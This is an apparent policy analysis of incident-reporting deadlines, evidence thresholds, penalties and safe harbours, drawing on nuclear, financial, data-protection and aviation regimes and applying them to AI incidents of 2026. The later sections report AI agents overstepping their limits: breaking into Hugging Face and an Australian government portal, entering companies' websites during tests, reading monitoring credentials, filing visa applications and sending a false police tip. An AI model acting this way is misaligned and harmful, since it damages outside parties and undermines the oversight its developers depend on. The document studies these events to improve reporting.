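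The NRC has tried to reduce retractions by changing when the reporting deadline starts to run. A draft supplement to its *Event Report Guidelines*, published in April 2024 and followed by a final version that September (LaFlamme, 2024), warns that counting from when a degraded condition occurs may produce more notices that plants later withdraw. If a plant can't readily tell whether the condition exists, the draft counts "discovery" from when an evaluation supports the conclusion that it does. In one example, tests at a plant found 4 leaking fuel rods and 12 possible leaks. The plant did not have to notify the NRC while it investigated, and further tests found no additional failures.

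This avoided a false alarm, but it also raised the evidence threshold for the first stage, so the NRC would have heard later if the 12 rods had been leaking. When an AI agent may have copied itself to an outside server, an earlier warning would be worth the risk of having to withdraw the notice.

### What the AI rules ask for at each stage

Under the EU's code of practice, the first report on a serious incident must contain seven items, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists:

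- the start and end dates, or the best estimates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of its involvement
- the developer's response
- any action it recommends to the authorities

The developer gives these to the best of its knowledge and updates them every four weeks. The final report adds any related patterns and the root cause analysis, which must describe the model outputs that led to the incident.

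Under the code, the final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, so a developer that takes 100 days to resolve an incident has until day 160. A nuclear plant's 60 days run from discovery. The code's rule allows for ongoing investigations, but it also lets a developer postpone the final report by keeping the incident open. The updates due every four weeks reduce the harm from such a delay, provided they contain new information.

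The official reporting template also seems to lack a clear place to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, which act legal says one would expect.

Article 73(5) of the AI Act lets a company submit an incomplete initial report and follow it with a complete one, but it doesn't list what either must contain. The contents of the first report matter because the national authority will often have to act before the complete one arrives. According to the European Commission's page on the article, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification.

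The Commission's draft template fills some of the gap. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies would describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the definitive root cause for the final report. Companies would also give an incident's end date, but the template doesn't define it, so one company could give the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped.

### Final reports that never come

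DORA's first year provides some evidence of how staged reporting can fail. By 5 February 2026, financial firms had submitted final reports on 3,383 major incidents from 2025, but had submitted none for about 15 per cent of the major incidents they had notified that year. If the 3,383 are the other 85 per cent, about 600 final reports were missing.

Some of the missing final reports were not overdue. But a firm that sent its first notice on 31 December and then met every deadline would have had to submit its final report in the first days of February. Most of the missing reports were probably late or from firms that had updated an intermediate report, which gave them another month. Some incidents may also have turned out not to be major. The European Supervisory Authorities plan to help national regulators find the overdue cases in 2026.

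Missing final reports can also distort the statistics, because the authorities left those incidents out of their analysis. Firms classed 10 per cent of the completed cases as cybersecurity incidents. Cyberattacks may take longer to investigate, and if they made up half of the missing cases, the true share would be 16 per cent.

A final report may still be incomplete. In 15 per cent of the completed cases, firms left the cost field blank. About a third of firms filled in the field for money recovered in ways the authorities couldn't reconcile, and some entered dates instead of amounts. In 2026 the authorities are introducing automated checks, which should catch errors like these when a firm submits the form.

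The published figures do not show how many first notices arrived on time or how much the information improved between stages, so they can't establish that three stages work better than two.

### Paperwork during the response

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to abolish prompt notices for non-emergency events, arguing, among other things, that they distract key staff who are dealing with the event. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) disagreed in part. A plant knows at once that it is issuing a press release, so reporting that takes only a phone call. But deciding whether an unfamiliar technical condition is reportable may take considerable work.

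Deciding whether to report may take more time than the notices themselves. One commenter estimated that each plant operator carries out 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end in no report, while the NRC expects about 2.3 notices a year from each reactor. Clearer criteria can help. Reports on the loss of emergency capabilities fell from hundreds a year to about 50 or 60 after the NRC endorsed more specific guidance in 2014.

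In June 2024, NRC staff proposed ending six kinds of prompt notice. In *Proposed Rule*, Furstenau (2024) accepted that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, but expected normal inspections to keep the agency sufficiently informed. One staff member objected that the work would shift to the NRC's inspectors at the plants. Another suggested keeping several of the notices and extending the eight-hour limit, which would reduce the burden on the plants without losing the information.

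An AI developer can reduce the distraction by having someone who isn't containing the incident write the report. This is easier for a large company than for a small one.

### When the first account sticks

A mistaken first notice can become the official story. Suppose a developer writes on the first day that no customer data left the company, because nobody has found evidence of a leak yet. Journalists repeat the statement, and executives become reluctant to correct it. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

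The form can make corrections easier by separating "we have found no evidence of this" from "we have ruled this out". The authority should also keep every version. In the Three Mile Island record, a retraction notice appears above the original text, so readers can see what the plant first reported and that it later withdrew the report.

### A model form for an AI incident

The next table applies a four-stage form to the invented incident of March 2027, in which an AI agent copied customer records to an outside server. An engineer read the alert on 8 March, and all four deadlines run from then. The team reached a reasonable belief on 10 March and found the cause on 31 March.

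The form adapts an idea from Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template, in which reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The form uses "suspected" instead of "estimated" because many of its fields are not numbers.

| Field | 24 hours (9 March) | 72 hours (11 March) | 15 days (23 March) | 60 days (7 May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact person, model and version | Known | Known | Known | Known |
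| What the system did | Suspected | Known | Known | Known |
| Whether it is still happening | Suspected | Known | Known | Known |
| Whether others may be exposed | Unknown | Suspected | Suspected | Known |
| Dates of the event, alert and discovery | Event date suspected, others known | Known | Known | Known |
| Steps taken and changes planned | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| People affected | Not due | Suspected | Known | Known |
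| The agent's tools and permissions | Not due | Known | Known | Known |
| Cause | Not due | Unknown | Suspected | Known |
| Safeguards that failed | Not due | Not due | Suspected | Known |
| Related incidents and near misses | Not due | Not due | Suspected | Known |
| Lasting remedies and test results | Not due | Not due | Not due | Known |

The first notice has only six fields, and the developer can send it before being reasonably sure that the incident happened. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer at every stage, but from day 15 the developer must explain what it has done to find out. If it still doesn't know the cause on day 60, it files the final report anyway and gives a date for an update. The authority decides when to close the case, so the developer can't postpone the final report by leaving the incident open.

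The authority assigns a number at the first stage, and every later report carries it. The developer can withdraw a notice at any time by giving a reason, but must keep the evidence in case the authority disagrees.

### What to preserve from the first hour

Evidence can disappear long before the final report is due. Systems overwrite logs, and engineers change settings to stop the incident. The developer should therefore suspend automatic deletion as soon as someone takes an alert seriously, before deciding whether the event is reportable. Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines suggest most of what it should keep:

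- the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, with times, including those from before the incident
- the model version, settings, tools and permissions
- records of recent changes to the model, its safeguards or its access, and who approved them
- the original alert, and messages showing who saw it and when
- user complaints, news stories and other outside evidence

The developer should store these records so that any later change can be detected, and log who opens them. If the agent is still causing harm, engineers should stop it first. Otherwise, they should copy the system's state before repairing it. Article 73 requires providers to tell the authorities before an investigation alters the system in ways that could obscure the cause, so the model form includes a question about planned changes in the first notice.

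Preserving logs creates a privacy risk because they can contain users' conversations. Restricting access and keeping only the material relevant to the incident both reduce this risk. The code of practice requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

### When to ask about the cause

One view is that only the final report should have to give the cause. On 27 February 2025, a fault stopped T2, a central European payment system, for about 10 hours. Investigators traced it to a storage component that had failed in a way nobody had seen in similar systems. A bank that had to name the cause in its first notice could only have guessed. The NRC warned that a shorter deadline for its written reports might yield less information about root causes.

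But an early suspicion can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. If a developer reports a suspicion that a malicious web page hijacked its agent, other developers can block the page the same day. Sidhu and colleagues note that the reporting frameworks from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, include detailed questions about causes from the start. Their own template includes a question about suspected contributing factors in the first report and allows "unknown" as an answer.

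The better compromise is to ask on the first day whether others may be exposed, and to ask for a suspected cause by day 15. The authority then has a suspected cause even if the final report never arrives. If an authority received 200 first notices but asked about the cause only in the final report, and 15 per cent of final reports went missing, it would have no explanation for 30 incidents.

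## Penalties, confidentiality and safe harbours

Two developers with the same deadline and evidence threshold may still report differently, because the consequences of reporting can be far worse for one than for the other. A developer whose agent sent a stranger a meaningless email risks little by reporting it, while one whose agent leaked medical records can expect lawsuits, bad publicity and an investigation.

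### The cost of silence and the cost of reporting

Let *C* be what an incident costs the developer once it becomes known, including compensation, lost customers and regulatory attention. Let *F* be the fine for failing to report, and *q* the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident. A developer that reports pays *C* for certain. One that stays silent pays *C* and *F*, but only with probability *q*. If it considers only its own costs, it will report when

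qF > (1 − q)C.

The left side is the expected fine for silence. The right side is the extra cost the developer can expect from reporting.

Suppose *C* is $20 million and the chance of discovery is 1 per cent. Before any fine, reporting costs the developer $19.8 million more on average than staying silent. A fine of $1 million adds only $10,000 to the expected cost of silence. Raising the fine to $100 million brings that addition to $1 million, so the developer still saves money by keeping quiet. The next table shows the fine at which reporting becomes cheaper.

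| Chance of discovery | Fine needed if *C* is $20 million |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 million |
| 5% | $380 million |
| 20% | $80 million |
| 50% | $20 million |

Many companies obey reporting laws without making this calculation, so the figures apply to those that are reluctant to report. For them, an audit that raises the chance of discovery from 1 to 20 per cent has as much effect as a 25-fold increase in the fine.

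Outsiders can also raise the chance of discovery. The *Incident Investigations* page of Transluce, an AI research organisation, reports notable activity by AI agents on the public internet. But someone must still trace the activity to a company, and one of the page's October 2026 posts lists the model and operator as unknown. If outsiders notice 30 per cent of incidents and can trace 20 per cent of those, the chance of discovery is 6 per cent. The chance is lower still for incidents that never leave the developer's own computers.

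### Fines for late notices

Booking.com, the hotel website, learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' data. It told the Dutch privacy regulator on 7 February, 22 days after the GDPR's 72-hour limit had passed, and the regulator fined it €475,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*. The company had told the affected customers three days before it told the regulator. The company told SecurityWeek, a cybersecurity news site, that the fine concerned only the late notice, not its security or its handling of the breach.

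As a commentary on JD Supra pointed out, the regulator's press release did not make clear whether Booking.com had confirmed the breach on 13 January or had only received a first alert. If the company had needed a week to confirm the breach, and the reporting period had started only at that point, the notice would have been 15 days late instead of 22.

Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach late, according to the business journalist Hodge. Such fines can deter a company that has already missed the deadline from reporting at all.

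Suppose a breach will cost a company €1 million once it is known, the fine for never reporting is €10 million, and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. Staying silent has an expected cost of €1.1 million. A late report costs €1 million if there is no fine for lateness, so the company sends one. With a lateness fine of €475,000, the report costs €1.475 million and the company stays silent. A lateness fine below €100,000 would avoid this, but would also give companies less reason to report on time. One compromise is a lateness fine that starts low and rises with each day of delay, and a much larger fine for concealment.

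### Whether a duty to disclose encourages concealment

A disclosure law can make silence more valuable to a company that has had an incident. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious incident in a year. If no law requires disclosure and none of them discloses, customers learn nothing from a developer's silence, and the chance that a silent developer had an incident is 20 per cent. If a law persuades 15 of the 20 to report, only five of the 85 silent developers had an incident, or about 6 per cent. Customers then have more reason to trust silent developers, so the five have more to lose by reporting.

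The law in this example still reveals 15 incidents that nobody would otherwise have heard about. Similarly, Bisogni found that reported data breaches rose after US states passed notification laws. Stronger evidence on concealment would require a count of the incidents that managers knew about but did not report, which is rarely available.

Companies can also keep bad news from coming out by not investigating it. According to Fortune (2026), independent researchers reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki as a message board. Reuters, citing four anonymous sources, reported that some OpenAI researchers had known about this and wanted to investigate, but that colleagues, including some in the legal team, had suppressed the effort. OpenAI told Gizmodo that claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation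 were false. Even if the sources are right, a reporting duty may not have caused the suppression, because fear of publicity or lawsuits could also have done so.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory rules. A legal duty to report would help if companies generally obey the law, but it would help less with incidents that a company expects to stay hidden, unless the law also provided for audits.

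### The aviation bargain

US aviation has a scheme that rewards prompt reporting. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

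The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA has run it since 1976, because the FAA expected to learn more if the reports went to a body with no power to punish.

Each report form in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a strip with the reporter's name. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify the account before NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip. It later destroys the original report and keeps only an anonymous record, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone.

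The reporter also receives some protection if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
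- the person sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have

The deadline here only affects whether the reporter receives the waiver. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude on 1 June and notices at once. The pilot receives the waiver if the report is sent by 11 June. A report sent on 12 June is too late for the waiver, but it is still confidential, and sending it late is not an offence. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a late notice can itself be evidence of a violation.

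The waiver covers only the person named on the strip, so a captain cannot file on behalf of the first officer. This gives each crew member a reason to file separately. NASA said that several accounts of one incident give "a richer, fuller picture of what happened", according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2007). Analysts combine the accounts into one record, so the extra reports do not inflate the number of events.

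NASA's promises do not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name attached.

### What aviation reports can and cannot show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to simple repairs. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area of pavement for an open one. Analysts screen every report, but according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent enter the database.

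These totals show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers, but not how many they leave out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. The share is probably lower for pilots' errors, since a bird strike is rarely the crew's fault and often leaves visible damage.

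The waiver also affects which mistakes people report. Pilots often file to obtain it, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. They have most reason to file when the FAA is likely to find out about the mistake anyway. Suppose controllers can see one kind of error and not another, and each happens 1,000 times a year. If pilots report 60 per cent of the visible errors and 10 per cent of the invisible ones, the database will contain 600 reports of visible errors and 100 of invisible ones. An analyst who took these counts at face value would conclude that the visible error was six times as common.

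Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. A database like this is therefore better for learning how things go wrong than for measuring how often they do.

Two differences limit what AI regulators can copy from ASRS. NASA notes in a filing on the system that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, which may be the pilot's main worry, but a developer may worry more about lawsuits, which a regulator usually can't promise to prevent without new legislation. Anonymity is also harder to provide when there are few frontier developers, because removing the company's name from a report about an unusual agent may not stop a competitor from recognising the company.

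### The dispute over safe harbours for AI

A safe harbour is a promise that a timely, honest report will not be used against the reporter, or will reduce the penalty. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends pilot schemes to encourage candid, early reports. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to more events, so safe harbours would supplement legal duties.

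Supporters can argue that a safe harbour reduces the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of discovery, that fine was $80 million. If a safe harbour removed $15 million of the $20 million cost for companies that report, a fine of $5 million would be enough. At a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the fine would still have to be $480 million, so a safe harbour works best alongside audits, which raise the chance of discovery.

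Promising to protect reports may also improve what companies write. Without that protection, a lawyer has good reason to delete an engineer's early guess about which safeguard failed. Victims also lose little when the law protects a report if the company would otherwise have said nothing.

Opponents of safe harbours argue that victims may lose their best evidence. Someone harmed by an AI agent seldom has access to its logs or knows which tests the developer skipped, and the company's own account may be the only clear explanation of what happened. A broad safe harbour would also let a reckless developer escape responsibility by reporting quickly. Developers have less reason to spend money on preventing incidents if those incidents cost them less.

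Some companies also report incidents without the promise of a safe harbour, as Anthropic did with its model's visa applications. Suppose developers would report six of ten incidents anyway, and a safe harbour raises this to eight. The authority then gives up penalties in eight cases to learn about two more. That could be worthwhile if one of the two reveals a serious hazard, but may not be if both are trivial.

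The main empirical question is therefore how many additional reports a safe harbour would produce, and nobody knows the answer for AI. A pilot scheme could help answer it if auditors sampled developers' logs before and after the scheme began.

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Fines, for example, may hold companies to account but deter them from reporting voluntarily. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both could require separate systems. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* similarly treats voluntary reports as complementary to mandatory ones.

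Several narrower protections would give up less accountability than full immunity.

| Protection | What the developer gains | What victims and regulators keep |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the report but not the facts | Nobody can use the report as evidence against it | Logs, emails and testimony about the same event |
| Waive fines but not damages | A smaller regulatory penalty, or none | The right of victims to sue |
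| Exclude serious cases | Protection for near misses and honest mistakes | Full liability for deaths, crimes and deliberate acts |
| Send reports to a separate body | The regulator does not see them | The power to act on information from other sources |

Protecting the report but not the facts it describes is probably the most useful of these. Suppose a developer writes that it skipped a final safety test, and its agent later deletes a customer's files. The customer could not present the report in court but could still demand the test records and question the engineers. That helps only if the customer knows the agent was involved and the records still exist. The law should make the protection conditional on telling the people harmed and preserving the evidence.

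The case for protecting AI incident reports is strongest for near misses and early notices of suspected incidents. Protecting a near-miss report does not deprive a victim of evidence, and an early notice contains the guesses that companies are most afraid to write down. The case is much weaker for a final report on a death, because the authority can require that report by law and check it against the logs.

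### When the other party can publish

A company has less to gain from silence when someone else already knows about the incident. In October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during tests by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs. Both organisations published reports on 13 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events and says that no private data was accessed.

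No regulator required either report, according to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026). Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

Neely argues that each organisation was disciplined by knowing that the other would publish. This is an inference about their motives, and Neely acknowledges that both also had reputational reasons to be open. But it fits the cost comparison, because if the other party is certain to publish, discovery is certain too, and silence saves nothing even if there is no fine. Readers can also compare the dates and claims in the two accounts, which gives each party a reason to be accurate.

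Sometimes one party to an incident discloses it before another does. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, discusses in *Addressing Recent Incidents* an incident that several of its customers had already disclosed. The firm acknowledged that a fictional company name in its test had matched a real web domain because of a human oversight.

This kind of discipline fails when the other party doesn't notice the incident or prefers to keep quiet. An evaluator may not want to embarrass a developer that pays it, and a hacked company may fear for its reputation. A law could make publication more likely by requiring developers to notify any outside organisation their agents affect, and by banning contract terms that stop that organisation from speaking about the incident.

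## Applying the rules to the AI incidents of 2026

During 2026 several developers learned that their models had entered or used outside computer systems without permission. Five of these incidents, involving OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have enough dates on record to compare with the reporting rules. Nobody appears to have been physically harmed in any of them.

### Five incidents and their dates

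On 11 July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents reached 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

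Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out what OpenAI did next. It contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July it began investigating a breach of its own systems, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during that investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two breaches were the same incident. It had publicly admitted its role by 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August.

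The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked a research model to find figures on medical spending. On 19 June (18 June in the United States), the model gained non-public access to a statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later dates from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

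OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Its review also found activity affecting three other Australian public bodies, listed in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). In at least one of these cases, the downloaded material appears to have been public already.

In May, Google's Gemini entered the websites of three companies during a security test run by the outside firm Irregular. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal approached the company. According to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), the model took no information.

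The other two incidents are Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and its 20 visa applications on a live State Department site. Claude filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October, after briefing the White House and notifying each agency involved.

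| Incident | Event | Developer's detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | To the EU's AI Office, – | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The same email | 23 September by Albanese, 28 September by OpenAI |
| Gemini test | May | – | – | – | By 19 September |
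| Police tip | July | Late September | Early October | To the White House by 9 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | – | By 9 October | To the White House by 9 October | 9 October |

A dash marks a missing date. For Hugging Face, the detection date is the day OpenAI recognised its own agents' role.

### Which rules applied

Few of these incidents had to be reported under any law, and New York's and Illinois' laws do not take effect until the start of 2027.

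| Incident | EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | California SB 53 (in force) | New York and Illinois (not yet in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | No, according to the state | Probably not |
| Medicare portal | Disputed, and the victim was outside the EU | Probably not | Probably not |
| Gemini test | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |
| Police tip | Unlikely | Probably not | Probably not |
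| Visa applications | Unlikely | Probably not | Probably not |

The state columns agree because the three laws use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. Only the Hugging Face entry for California reflects an official decision. Article 73 of the EU Act does not help because it covers only high-risk systems and most of these events happened before it took effect.

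The next table therefore shows when a report on each incident would have been due if the incident had been serious enough to require one. It uses the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches in the EU's code of practice, which applies only to developers that have signed the code. The five days begin when the developer knows its own model was involved.

| Incident | Clock start | EU code (5 days) | California (15 days) | New York and Illinois (72 hours, from 2027) | Developer's first notice |
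|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 25 July | 4 August | 23 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 12 August at the latest | 17 August | 27 August | 15 August | 10 September, to Services Australia |
| Gemini test | – | – | – | – | – |
| Police tip | Late September | Not a cybersecurity breach | Around mid-October | Around the end of September | Early October, to the police |
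| Visa applications | – | Not a cybersecurity breach | – | – | By 9 October, to the State Department |

Only the Medicare notice would clearly have missed every deadline. It came 14 days after California's limit and 26 days after the limit New York and Illinois have chosen. Anthropic's notice to the police would have met California's deadline even though it came more than two months after the tip.

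### Why California and the EU reached different answers

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording supports them. Apart from its clause on deception, it covers only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the theft of Hugging Face's code caused none of these.

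The deception clause is the closest fit. It requires that a model deceived its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Axios reports that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. This arguably subverted the company's monitoring, but taking a credential is not necessarily deception. The clause also requires an increase in catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show.

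State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. Despite SB 53's narrow threshold, the state's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can obtain the same facts as an incident report, but the authorities must first hear about the incident some other way.

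OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. The argument that it had no duty to do so rests on the Act's list of harms. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The point about property is probably the easiest to contest, since private code has value. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face still has its code, so copying it did no serious damage.

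The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines for general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding, so a court could still side with OpenAI. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

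OpenAI may have reported because the Commission's guidance made it risky not to, and because a notice would reveal little new information. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI was unlikely to keep its own role secret.

According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. That investigation seems to have been preliminary, because on 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. If it does, it may have to decide whether the Act covers incidents in testing at all, since it would make little sense to find OpenAI's report inadequate if the company did not have to file one.

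Developers may take this as a reason not to file doubtful reports. The Commission can reduce that risk by distinguishing a company that reports too little at first from one that reports nothing, and by saying what was missing from OpenAI's account.

### Delays in detection

Late detection explains most of the delay in at least three of the five cases. In the Medicare case, 54 of the 83 days between the breach and OpenAI's email passed before the security team documented it. Anthropic took about two months to notice the police tip and then perhaps a week or two to tell the police. A 24-hour deadline would have shortened that delay by less than a quarter.

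OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face found the attack first. The behaviour that led to the breach had already emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. Extending that monitoring to research would probably have helped more than any change to a reporting deadline.

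If Anthropic had noticed the first visa application in May and fixed the test, it might have prevented the other 19 in August. Anthropic's public account does not explain the gap between them, but it seems more likely that the company missed the first application than that it decided to let the tests continue.

Outside evaluators can also delay detection. Irregular ran the test in which Gemini entered the three companies' sites. Anthropic's review of earlier cybersecurity tests found four incidents, all in evaluations that one outside partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a rule starts the reporting deadline only when the developer finds out, an evaluator could know about an incident for weeks before anyone had to report it. The GDPR has the same gap when a contractor holds personal data.

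### Waiting for certainty

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August and told Services Australia 29 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company later explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the affected agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in October and promised immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

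The model had found a security flaw in a government server, and the delay gave other intruders an extra month to find it too. Services Australia began work on a repair within days of reading the email. It could have started in August with just the name of the affected service and a rough description of the flaw.

The extra month did not make the first notice reliable either. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But the company's statement of 28 September, which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI therefore had to correct its account despite the delay.

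Hugging Face handled its own uncertainty better. In its first notice, on 16 July, it described access to a limited set of internal data and service credentials and said it was still assessing the effect on customers. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected how long the attack had lasted, and on 30 July corrected what it had written about the role of third parties, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The first notice was still worth publishing, because customers who read it on 16 July could check their accounts 11 days before the full explanation appeared.

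A prompt notice also has to reach someone who will read it. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public and checked once a day. Staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Even if OpenAI had written on 12 August, the institute might not have heard until 21 August. A reporting law should therefore name one office that receives AI incident reports and has someone on duty.

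### No duty to report

None of the incidents clearly triggered a legal duty to report, and this matters most in the Gemini case. Google did not publish the incident because it did not regard it as "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It called the episode "mistaken identity". Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told The Verge that the model had believed the websites were part of the test, had stopped in all three cases and had "acted appropriately".

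Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. If they are counting from discovery, Google learned of the intrusions around late July. Google had decided that the facts did not call for disclosure, so it was not necessarily waiting for more of them.

Google's distinction between an agent that attacks the wrong target by mistake and one that knowingly leaves its test makes a poor reporting threshold, because the three companies faced an intrusion either way. It also requires the developer to judge why the model acted, which may be the hardest fact to establish. A threshold based on what happened, such as a model entering an outsider's system without permission, would be much easier to apply and audit. The distinction may still be sound for diagnosing the model, since the two kinds of agent have different faults.

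Sabin (2026) observed in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, by September, Google was one of the few leading AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse. Anyone comparing companies' safety by their disclosures that summer would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Google.

### Proposals to cover tests and near misses

To address these gaps, GovAI's September policy brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigation of the most serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs and show that they had made them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. The brief notes that the investigations of the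 Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered.

OpenAI had already asked California for a narrower change on 21 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as behaviour that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

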